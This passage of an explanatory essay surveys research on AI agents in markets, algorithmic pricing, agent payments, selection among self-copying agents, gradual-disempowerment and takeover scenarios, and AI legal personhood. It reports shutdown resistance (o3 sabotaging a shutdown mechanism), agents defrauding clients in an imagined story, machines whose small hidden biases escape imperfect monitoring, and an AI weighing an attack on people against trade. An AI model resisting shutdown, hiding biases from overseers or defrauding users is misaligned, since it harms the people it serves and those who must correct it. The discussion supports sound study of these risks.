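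Researchers at Microsoft built a larger test market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), in which up to 100 simulated customers and 300 businesses had their own agents. A customer might want a particular dish from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent could search for restaurants, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay. It started without information about which restaurants had what she wanted, and their agents didn't have her budget.

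The researchers measured a customer's gain as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The order's value is set at twice the average price of the food. If the order usually costs $15, its value is $30, and a suitable restaurant that charges $13 gives the customer a gain of $17. A restaurant that charges $11 but lacks the outdoor seating she required gives her a loss of $11, so choosing the cheapest offer can leave her worse off.

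GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when the system gave the agents the three best matches, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Most of the leading commercial models still beat a rule that simply picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. The smaller open-weight model Qwen3-14b sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much.

When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few restaurants no matter how many the search returned, which weakens the hope that agents will search much more widely than people.

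Bansal and colleagues also found that the agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. A restaurant would therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving its food. The market could reduce this advantage by holding all offers for a minute and then showing them together in random order. All the models tested came out before November 2025, so newer ones may have less of this bias.

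*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found a different weakness. It studied a market in which expert sellers know more than their customers, like a mechanic who can recommend a repair the car doesn't need. Both sides could refuse to trade. In some versions, AI sellers kept trading at a loss, and AI customers kept going back to sellers even though they would have earned more by staying out. In a comparable experiment with people, only about 50% to 60% of sellers took part. People protect themselves in such markets partly by refusing to trade, and an agent that seldom refuses is easier to exploit.

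### A separate economy for agents

Agents can already use common protocols to find services, pay for them and check one another's identity. But *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that no agent protocol yet determines who gets something when many agents compete for it at once. If agents just take what they can, the fastest or best-funded will tend to win.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose designing such rules before agents become common. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which agents trade with one another. Such an economy may emerge by accident, or people may build it on purpose. Sandbox economies vary in permeability, which is how much events inside them can affect the human economy, and vice versa. The researchers don't give a formula for permeability. At one extreme, agents trade in ordinary markets for ordinary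 money. At the other, the sandbox is completely sealed, which would make it useless to people.

A special currency could help separate the agents' markets from the rest of the economy. Suppose people hold agent credits worth $1 billion, but can exchange only $10 million of them for dollars each day. If trading agents caused a crash, the panic selling would spread more slowly, and regulators would have time to react. People holding the credits could still lose their savings. No single company can create this separation, because a rival that let its agents use ordinary money would probably attract customers.

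Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as compute or priority service. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Such an auction passes his "envy test" if no one prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

For example, two travellers, Ana and Ben, might start with 100 credits each. Ana's agent buys a room by the beach for 70, leaving her 30, and Ben's agent buys one near the station for 40, leaving him 60. If Ben had preferred Ana's room with 30 credits left over, his agent would have bid more than 70 for it, since it started with the same budget. The agents can also trade concessions. If Ana's agent gave up a room that Ben wanted more, Ben's agent could pay her in credits, which she could use for something she cares about more.

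Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid better, and people without agents would be left out. Someone could also use false identities to collect extra budgets, so the system would have to check that each account belonged to a different person. If people could buy credits with dollars, the rich would soon have larger budgets. The auction therefore works best when the currency is hard to exchange, though this makes the currency less useful outside the sandbox.

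People could use the same currency to pay agents to work towards a shared goal, such as reducing plastic pollution or preparing for a pandemic. Tomašev and colleagues call this a mission economy. It might coordinate thousands of agents without anyone directing each of them, but someone has to decide what earns a reward. If the system pays for every kilogram of plastic handed in, an agent might buy new plastic and hand that in. People would also have to agree on the goal and what to give up for it, which they can't do through an auction.

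### How well a stand-in can know someone

An agent may negotiate well and still misunderstand the person it acts for. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models people looking for a partner, such as a spouse or an employee. Each personality is a point in a k-dimensional space, and each person has an AI clone whose point is close to theirs but not exact. People can meet a few others at random and choose the most compatible, or accept the person whose clone is most compatible with their own clone.

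Liang proves that meeting a finite number of people in person gives a better match, on average, than searching through infinitely many clones. A large enough search can find two clones that fit each other almost perfectly, but the people they represent will still differ because both clones contain errors. Those errors remain however many clones are added, while meeting more people keeps improving the best real match.

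Liang also shows that if personality has enough dimensions, meeting only two people is better than searching any number of clones. This second result depends more on the details of the model. Consider a variant in which people differ independently in 100 traits, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and the variance of a clone's error in each trait is a tenth of the variance among people. The average squared distance between two people with perfectly matched clones is then about 9% of the distance between strangers:

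0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.09

Meeting two people in person and choosing the better one would cut the distance between strangers by only about 7%, so the clones do far better. Two meetings would beat the clones in this variant only if the variance of the clones' errors were more than 13 times the variance among people.

A matching service could also combine the two methods, with clones drawing up a shortlist and people meeting the candidates. Many purchases are much simpler than choosing a spouse. An agent looking for the cheapest charger for a particular laptop needs very little information about its owner.

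Small errors can still matter if many agents make the same ones, as copies of one model might. Hadfield and Koh warn that prices could then stop reflecting what people want, and producers would make too much of whatever the agents wrongly favoured.

### When sellers' agents keep prices high

Agents that set prices for sellers may learn not to compete. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing programs kept prices above the competitive level when they interacted repeatedly. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day when both charge a high price and $400 a day when both charge a low one. If one undercuts the other, it earns $1,500 a day until its rival responds. If the rival takes a day to respond, the first station gains $500, then loses $600 for each day that prices stay low. If the rival's program responds within a minute, the gain is about 35 cents, so neither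 station has much reason to cut its price, even without an agreement.

Some evidence of this comes from outside simulations. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Among stations that appeared to adopt it, profit margins rose at those with local competitors but not at those without any. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. Assad and colleagues inferred which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, which is less direct evidence than purchase records.

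Researchers disagree about why the programs do this. They may learn to punish price cuts, or they may stop experimenting before they discover that a lower price would earn more. In the second case, making them try more prices should bring prices down. Language models could also fail to keep an agreement, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Vending-Bench when it undercut the minimum price it had proposed.

Customers' agents could strengthen or weaken price competition. They can send every customer to a cheaper shop, which makes undercutting more rewarding, but public prices let rivals match a cut at once, which leaves less to gain from it. Private quotes would help competition because a seller could give one customer a discount without its rivals seeing it.

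A customer's agent might even lower the price of a product that has no competitors. If headphones cost $20 to make and are worth $100 to a customer, the only seller can charge almost $100. If her agent never recommended them above $50, the seller would have to choose between a $30 profit and nothing. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which agents bias their recommendations this way to bring down a monopolist's price. The tactic works only if the seller believes the customer won't overrule her agent.

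### How much agents buy in late 2026

The clearest count of payments by software comes from x402, a system developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets a program pay for a service when requesting it. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the research company Chainalysis found more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain linked to Coinbase. More than 87% of the payments made in the 16 months to September 2026 were for ten cents or less, according to a Turkish article, *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*. Programs bought things like data, code checks and answers from AI models, so most of these payments were by agents buying supplies for their work rather than shopping for people.

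iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) puts the value at about $24 million for some 75 million payments over 30 days in July. That is an average of 32 cents, so a small share of larger payments must account for most of the money. By comparison, Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that Americans spent about $17.5 million a minute online at the busiest time of that day. The whole month of x402 payments would cover about 82 seconds of it. The x402 figures leave out anything an agent buys with an ordinary card. They may also include payments by simple programs that aren't AI agents.

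AI has a much larger role in helping people choose. Adobe found that visits to US shopping sites from AI services were 91% higher on Cyber Monday 2026 than a year earlier, and that these visitors were 72% more likely to buy something than others. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) notes that Adobe counts people who click on a link in an AI service, and doesn't give their share of all visits or sales. But etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports that another company, Quantum Metric, found a lower purchase rate for visits from AI services in the five days before Cyber Monday, at 3.01% compared with 3.82% for all visits. Quantum Metric also found that automated shopping agents placed far fewer orders than people did.

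The software company Salesforce forecast that AI would "influence" $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday, or 21% of the total, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026). The estimate includes purchases by human shoppers who received AI recommendations, so the share bought by agents would be smaller. Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, also found that 31% of consumers had tried a personal agent, but only 8% had let AI buy something for them.

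## Economies in which agents mostly serve one another

When AI agents buy data or code checks from one another, they are usually still working for people, just as a steel mill that sells to carmakers is working for the people who buy the cars. This stops being true only when the chain of purchases no longer ends with a person. Agents would then produce mainly to make more agents, along with the computers and power stations to run them. A large share of the economy's income would have to go unclaimed by people, which could happen if agents owned themselves or if machines diverted output without their owners noticing.

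### How selection would work

One argument for expecting such economies is Darwinian. Agents use different methods, and profitable agents or their owners can pay for copies that inherit those methods. After many rounds of copying, most agents use the methods that earned the most. This can happen even if nobody wants those methods to spread and no agent plans it or wishes to survive.

In the story, Agent A, the imaginary freelance programmer, used to repeat failed fixes when debugging, so it gives its first copy, Agent B, a note about keeping a log of every attempted fix. Agent B solves its first bug with half the tokens. A descendant called Agent F bids below the usual rate and wins far more jobs, while Agent G takes on work that is too hard and goes broke. Within six months, thousands of descendants are competing for too few jobs. Agent S finds that some clients pay 20% in advance, so it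 takes the money and disappears. Its descendants then post fake jobs to get free work out of other agents. Agent T, cheated twice, helps build a platform where agents can trade safely with one another, without any people.

The story works only if an agent can earn more than it costs to run, which is the hardest step. The inherited notes must also help, although a note based on a coincidence would be just as easy to copy. Frauds must multiply faster than platforms can ban them. The agents on the new platform still need customers elsewhere to pay for their compute.

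Selection depends on differences in growth, so a little enforcement can reverse it. Suppose honest agents increase by 5% a week and fraudulent ones by 10%, starting with one fraud for every hundred honest agents. The frauds would catch up in just under two years. If platforms also shut down 5% of the frauds each week, the frauds would grow by only 4.5% a week and never catch up:

1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045

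### Machines that make machines

Selection could cause trouble even if people owned every machine and could unplug it. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show this with a model of an economy in which machines turn electricity into output. Software on each machine divides the output between consumer goods and new machines, and every new machine gets a copy of its maker's software. Each machine makes h new machines before it turns to consumer goods. Machines last one round, so the ideal is h = 1, where each machine replaces itself and uses the rest of its electricity to make goods for people.

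Suppose a machine that receives e units of electricity makes 4e/(1 + e) units of output, and each unit of output can be one consumer good or one machine. If there are 100 units of electricity, the best arrangement is 100 machines with one unit each. Each machine then makes two units, its own replacement and one consumer good, so people get 100 goods a round.

Suppose a copying error produces a machine with h = 1.1. It makes 1.1 machines and 0.9 goods. If nobody can tell it from the others, it gets the same electricity, and its line grows by 10% a round while ordinary machines only replace themselves. After 50 rounds it has about 117 descendants. The line keeps growing until the electricity is spread so thinly that each machine can make only one unit of output, which it uses to replace itself. In this example, that happens at 300 machines. Total output has risen from 200 to 300, but people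 get none of it.

If buyers could read the software, prices would prevent this. At the efficient prices in the example, a consumer good, an ordinary machine and a unit of electricity would each cost $1. Buyers could refuse to pay anything for machines with h above 1. The owner of a machine with h = 1.1 would then spend $1 on electricity and take in only $0.90, all from consumer goods, so she would leave it switched off.

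Ely and Szentes think buyers will more likely have an imperfect measure of how many machines the seller's machine produced. They prove that however accurate this measure is, as long as it isn't perfect, the efficient outcome is unstable. The only stable outcome is the one where people get nothing. The reason is that small deviations are much harder to detect than large ones. Even if buyers scrap every machine with a suspicious reading, the line grows each round by a factor of

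h × (chance that the reading looks normal)

Suppose readings can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards that limit. An ordinary machine then never gives a reading above 1.1. A machine with h = 1.1 gives one half the time, so its line shrinks quickly, since 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. But a machine with h = 1.01 gives itself away only 0.5% of the time, and its line grows:

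1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005

### What the proof depends on

The result depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with h = 1.01 in 5% of cases, and its line would shrink by about 4% a round. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the probability of an error changes smoothly, so the largest errors are extremely rare. This assumption is reasonable for many measurements, but the theorem might not apply if an inspector had a sharp enough test.

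The theorem also doesn't specify how long the takeover would take. With errors of up to 0.1, the fastest-growing variant doubles in about 140 rounds. If the measure were ten times as accurate, doubling would take about 14,000 rounds. That is more than a thousand years for machines that last a month, but about 38 years for software that copies itself daily. People would have plenty of time to react in the first case and perhaps enough in the second.

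Buyers in the model judge a machine by a single reading from the machine that made it. Real buyers could keep records of whole product lines, and an excess of 1% that is undetectable in one machine would be obvious in the average of ten thousand. People in the model also can't change the software. By the end of the model, electricity is free because nobody can do anything useful with it, so anyone who could program a machine to make bread would have a strong reason to do it.

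Hadfield and Koh call the result a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, under which competitive markets use resources efficiently if certain conditions hold. The result is better read as a warning about small hidden biases than as a forecast. An AI system that slightly favours its maker's products when ordering software could spread in the same way, and perhaps nobody would check for the bias.

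### Companies that lose touch with people

An economy could stop serving people even without copying errors. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could grow enormously without benefiting anyone.

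Alexander raises the main objection himself. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to people or to those companies, and behind every fund there should eventually be a human investor. An economic loop without people would therefore have to form by accident, unless someone rich paid for it. His example is a company that trades mining robots for steel and another that trades steel for mining robots. If a robot mines ten tonnes of steel in its lifetime and takes five tonnes to build, the two companies could double in size with each generation of robots. But the ore is on someone's land. If the landowner charges five tonnes per robot, the companies can only replace the robots they have, and the landowner gets the whole surplus.

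He also suggests that the link to people could weaken gradually. If there are a hundred layers of companies between a mine and its final customers, and each layer serves the next one slightly badly, the errors could add up. If each passed on 99% of what people wanted, only 37% would reach the mine:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Some of these errors would presumably cancel out, and customers who got the wrong product would complain or stop paying. This weakens the argument, though less for raw materials that people never see than for goods they buy directly.

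Competition plays a larger role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, then let it manage their staff, and those that don't do so fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, forming what Critch calls a production web. They retire their workers on generous terms and sell goods so cheaply that nobody can show in court that customers are worse off. By the time people object, they depend too much on these companies to shut them down. The companies eventually exhaust farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

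Critch tells the story several ways. In one version, software replaces managers first, and in another, it replaces engineers first. In a third, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. The ending is the same each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Fixing one company would therefore not be enough, so he recommends reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

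The story is less clear about why companies would stop serving their owners. A company that did what its shareholders wanted could automate everything and still pay dividends. Perhaps boards would give up control to keep pace with rivals. If weekly meetings with an AI chief executive slow a company down, and its rivals have cancelled theirs, the board may cancel its own, even though every board would prefer that they all kept meeting. This explains how owners might lose oversight, but not why no company would sell drinking water to people with money. The final steps therefore seem to need AI systems whose aims differ from their owners'.

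*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and the state. It starts from the fact that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. People can steer the economy deliberately, with boycotts and strikes, but mostly they steer it without trying, because companies need customers and workers. If AI replaced their labour, they would lose much of this influence. The change could also reinforce itself, since people have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take.

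A government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They compare this with oil-rich states, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

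| Account | Why people lose influence | Must AI systems disobey their owners? | What people would have to fail to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying machines | Machines that copy themselves too often spread | Yes, slightly | Track product lines or write better software |
| Ascended economy | Companies replace people in one role after another | Not at first | Collect the profits |
| Production web | Companies and countries that slow down fall behind | Probably, by the end | Agree to slow down together |
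| Gradual disempowerment | Companies and states no longer need people's work | No | Use their votes and wealth in time |

### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom considered how advanced minds might flourish under competition and still lose what makes their lives worth living. He suggested that people enjoy humour, music and play partly because these helped their ancestors show off qualities that are hard to fake. If a simple test could reveal the same qualities, minds that never played would have more time for work and might outcompete the rest. Minds might also hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules until no conscious being remained. The result could be a highly complex society with nobody whose welfare mattered. He thought only a singleton, a single highest authority, could reliably steer evolution away from such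 outcomes.

Competition doesn't have to eliminate everyone who enjoys life, however. Suppose a person and a self-owning agent start with equal fortunes, and both earn 10% a year. The agent reinvests everything, while the person spends 1% of her fortune each year, so it grows by 9%. After a century, the agent holds about 71% of their combined wealth, but her fortune is more than 5,000 times its original size. She has lost relative influence but can still live very well, unless the agent bids up the price of something neither can produce, such as land.

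### Whether owners would claim the surplus

The owner of an agent can also take the profits before the agent reinvests them. If owned agents remain the most common kind, the surplus will belong to people, who will probably want to spend some of it. The bigger difficulty is that a few owners may reinvest nearly everything while most people own very little. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a foreign owner who reinvests untaxed income gradually acquires close to 70% of a country's capital. No AI system owns anything in that simulation, but a self-owning agent that saved its income could increase its share of capital in the same way.

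Spending by owners might not fully replace spending by workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) works out how much owners would have to spend. Suppose a worker earns $100 for a task and spends $80 of it on the goods of the firms in the model. AI then does the task for $40, and the worker finds other work that replaces 30% of the lost pay. The firms lose $56 of sales, since $80 × 0.7 = $56, while their owners save $60. To make up for the lost sales, the owners would have to spend this share of their savings on the same goods:

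$56 ÷ $60 ≈ 93%

Rich people usually spend much less of any extra income than that. The paper concludes that owners' spending narrows the gap but can't close it at realistic values. Even so, weak sales to people don't automatically lead companies to produce for agents. A company with unsold goods may cut production or prices instead, and it can switch to serving agents only if they have money to spend.

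### Breeders and voters

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks expects natural selection to favour selfish AI systems. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, responds with the example of domestication. Dogs have also evolved under selection, but most are friendly because people chose which ones to breed. Boudry and Friederich argue that people with foresight will likewise choose which AI systems to copy, and may choose obedient ones even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be very dangerous.

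But breeders can select only for traits they can detect. In a forum post also called *the selfish machine*, one of the two quotes Darwin's remark that people can act only on "external and visible characters". The machines in Ely and Szentes's model get past their buyers because of this limit. Domestication therefore protects customers well against an agent that openly cheats them, but much less against one that cheats them by 1%.

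Ordinary companies have competed for centuries without abandoning their customers, which counts against the idea that selection leads away from human wants. But those companies always needed people's money and labour. They also copy one another's methods badly, because much of what a successful company knows is hard to write down, whereas a copy of an agent can inherit everything the original knows. And selection among companies has sometimes worked against their customers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to influence governments and public opinion.

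People could also use the law to limit copying, for example by requiring hosting companies to identify who is responsible for an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents a special kind of corporation with human owners, expects the remedies for disempowerment to be largely political, since people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that owners have little inclination to let an agent spend the corporation's assets on the agent's own aims. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that elections may matter less once a government no longer needs its citizens as taxpayers, officials or soldiers. But governments will still need human soldiers for some time, and voters could act before that changes.

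In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do under threat. In these scenarios feedback always makes matters worse, whereas in history people have organised, protested and fought over new technology. Expectations alone can cause upheaval. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička thinks that people who expect AI to overtake them may likewise transform society before that happens, which he calls a social singularity.

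He makes a good case that the slide would not be smooth, but conflict doesn't guarantee that people keep control. In Critch's third version, people demand a shutdown, and governments find they would have to fight a civil war to get one. Resistance in one country could also send automated production to another. Resistance would be much more effective early on, when companies still need local workers and customers.

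### What the drift would look like early on

Total output is a poor warning sign. In the machine example, it rises by half at the original prices while consumption falls to nothing. Gross domestic product would count all the new machines, including those that only replace worn-out ones. Net domestic product subtracts the replacements, and it would fall from 100 to zero. Governments already publish estimates of both, but the gap between them can also widen for harmless reasons, such as the use of short-lived computers.

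Kulveit and colleagues also propose recording AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make, and measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Judging by the x402 payments described earlier, that amount is still tiny. The share of this spending that people neither ordered nor benefited from would be more informative, but payment records alone can't show it.

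Investigators could look for signs of selection, such as families of agents that keep growing despite customer complaints, or AI systems that choose their own developer's products more often than price and quality justify. They could test for this bias by giving an AI buyer the same offers with the sellers' names swapped. A bias that grew from one generation of agents to the next would be better evidence of selection than bias in a single model.

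High investment would be an ambiguous sign for years, because companies that build data centres for human customers also spend heavily before they earn anything. But investors in an ordinary boom expect to get their money back, and they sell their shares when they stop believing they will. It would be more worrying if automated companies kept reinvesting for decades and no shareholder could make them pay a dividend. Rising electricity and land prices would be a more urgent sign if most people's incomes weren't keeping up, because relative disempowerment would then be starting to become absolute.

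## Who owns the agents, who answers for them and who receives the income

Owners of shares in an automated company can demand a dividend only if courts will enforce their rights as shareholders. The law also determines who pays when an agent does damage, and whether an agent can own anything. Governments have three broad options: make a registered person answerable for each agent, let companies own agents like any other software, or make an agent a legal person with its own assets.

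### What each option rewards

Suppose an agent earns its owner $1,000 a year after costs, but each year it has a 1% chance of doing $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $2,000 a year, so the agent does more harm than good. The owner could pay someone $500 a year to check its work, which would cut the chance of damage to 0.1% and the expected damage to $200. The agent would then be worth running, with an expected net gain of $300 a year ($1,000 − $500 − $200). Whether anyone pays for the checks depends on how much each party could lose.

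| Who answers for the damage | Most they can lose | Expected profit without checks | Expected profit with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registered person who can pay in full | $200,000 | −$1,000 | $300 |
| A company with $20,000 | $20,000 | $800 | $480 |
| An agent with $50 of its own | $50 | About $1,000 | About $500 |

Only the registered person has a reason to buy the checks. The company skips them because its shareholders can't lose more than the company holds. It would buy them if it had more than about $56,000 at risk, so large companies have a stronger incentive to do so than small ones.

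Registration works less well than the table suggests. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. A principal usually answers only for acts within the authority she gave her agent or appeared to give it, and an instruction to go and make $1 million leaves that authority very vague. If courts excused three-quarters of the damage in the example as unforeseeable, the checks would save the owner only $450, so she would skip them too. Someone with no money could also be paid to register thousands of agents, and suing her would be pointless.

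Hadfield and Koh think that if an agent had legal personhood, the law would have to require it to hold assets that a court could seize. The agent would also have to care about losing them, which depends on how its developers trained it. Compulsory insurance could replace most of the assets. An insurer would charge a little over $200 a year if it could confirm the checks, and over $2,000 if it couldn't. The higher premium is more than the agent earns, so the agent would need the checks to stay in business. But the same insurance would also correct the small company's incentives, so insurance is a weak argument for personhood.

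Any of the three systems could also keep records of how agents behaved. Customers could then avoid agents that had cheated, although Hadfield and Koh warn that long records may steer everyone towards a few established agents. If records were permanent, a single accident could shut an agent out of the market.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that American law may already let software control property without being a legal person. His method uses a limited liability company, which has members instead of shareholders and sets most of its own rules in an operating agreement. The founder, who is the only member, writes an agreement that commits the company to follow a program's output. She then puts money into the company and resigns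 as a member. The company is still a legal person and owns the money, but only the program controls how it is spent.

Many states dissolve a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads the model law behind many state statutes as letting the operating agreement override this rule. If a court disagreed, two companies could still satisfy the rule by each becoming the other's only member. A program that controlled both companies would come close to owning itself.

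Matthew Scherer disputed this reading of the law in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). The 90-day period makes most sense as time to find a new member after the only one has died, and a judge might well refuse to let a company use it to operate without people permanently. An operating agreement with no remaining parties is also odd. Lynn LoPucki accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the method works, but considered it dangerous. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human controllers helps most, and doubted that states would stop them, because states compete to attract company registrations.

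A company without members would also have trouble opening a bank account, because American banks generally have to identify a person who controls the company first. It would have to name somebody, or keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet and buy only from suppliers that accept cryptocurrency.

### The law in late 2026

No major legal system treats an AI agent as a person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons", but by 2020 the Parliament's position was that AI systems have no legal personality.

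An agent can make a binding contract for someone else. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The contract binds the people or companies that used the programs. Courts have tended to reject attempts to avoid responsibility for what a program does. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed.

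California adopted a similar principle in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill that stops developers from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI acted autonomously, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025). In the European Union, new product liability rules due to apply from December 2026 cover software, so software makers can be liable for defects even if they were careful.

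Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with such bills since 2022. Four of the bills became law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's statute (Utah Legislature, 2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. Its definition of legal personhood includes the rights of persons other than individuals, so the ban also covers the limited kind of personhood that companies have. Tennessee's law, which the law firm Orrick dates to 23 April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the word "person" throughout the state's code, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation.

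Other attempts have stalled. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026), but the bill did not get past the Senate (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order*, KGOU, 2026). Ohio's House Bill 469 would stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives (*Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, Fox News). Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, also chairs the committee considering it. In November 2026 he said that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote (*Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, News 5 Cleveland).

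One Missouri bill would have attributed any assets associated with an AI system to people or organisations, according to LegiList's *Creates provisions relating to artificial intelligence* (2026). LegiPlex's *Missouri Senate Bill SB859* (2026) describes another that would have let courts make a parent company pay for harm done by a subsidiary's AI, which would have weakened the small company's reason to skip the checks. The only AI provision the legislature passed that year concerned the advertising of AI therapy, according to Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026).

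The enacted bans don't clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the company is the legal person and the program only directs its actions. The Ohio bill and the first Missouri bill come closer to preventing it, because they would bar AI systems from executive roles. Ohio's proposed rule on bank accounts is aimed at self-owning agents, but it might also restrict owned ones, for example by stopping a firm like Andon Labs from letting an agent handle the firm's own money.

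Supporters of the bans mostly argue that they keep people responsible. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said companies might otherwise blame a self-driving car for a crash (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counters that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. California's rule addresses the worry directly without deciding anything about personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, sued over Utah's law in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional.

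A later legislature can repeal these laws, so The Regulatory Review's objection that they permanently settle the question of AI personhood seems too strong. But supporters of AI rights would first have to win a vote for them, which would be difficult in a chamber that had just voted 94 to 2 against them.

### The case for giving agents rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue, mainly because they think this would protect people. They consider a capable AI system whose goals conflict with ours. People can switch it off or retrain it at will, and it has no lawful way to keep anything it earns. Each side then has a reason to attack before the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the system had these rights, the two sides could trade, and each would lose a continuing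 income by starting a fight. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be mistreated would reduce the danger as much on its own, because people would gain little by respecting it.

In a simple version of the argument, the system earns R a year from lawful trade and discounts future income at a rate r. An attack would succeed with probability p and bring it W. The system does better by keeping the peace if

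R ÷ r > p × W

If an AI system earns $20 million a year from trade and discounts future income at 10% a year, peace is worth $200 million to it. If a successful attack would bring in $1 billion, the system keeps the peace as long as the chance of success is below 20%. Without rights, it earns nothing from trade, so even a small chance of success makes an attack worthwhile, unless the system would lose something by failing.

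This assumes that the system has lasting goals and weighs gains and losses in pursuing them. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. That is some evidence of resistance, but a reaction in a staged test may not reflect a goal the model would pursue for years. If developers could reliably train agents to accept being switched off, people would have much less to gain from bargaining for their cooperation. Salib and Goldstein worry about the case where that training fails.

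The argument also works only if R is large, and for most agents it may not be. Competition from copies could leave a free agent earning little more than the cost of its compute, with almost nothing to lose. Matthew Barnett, who has argued for AI autonomy on both practical and moral grounds, expects agents to earn more than this while they are few, and perhaps for longer if regulation makes new ones expensive to create. But then agents would have something to lose partly because a rule keeps them scarce, whereas Salib and Goldstein attribute this to rights.

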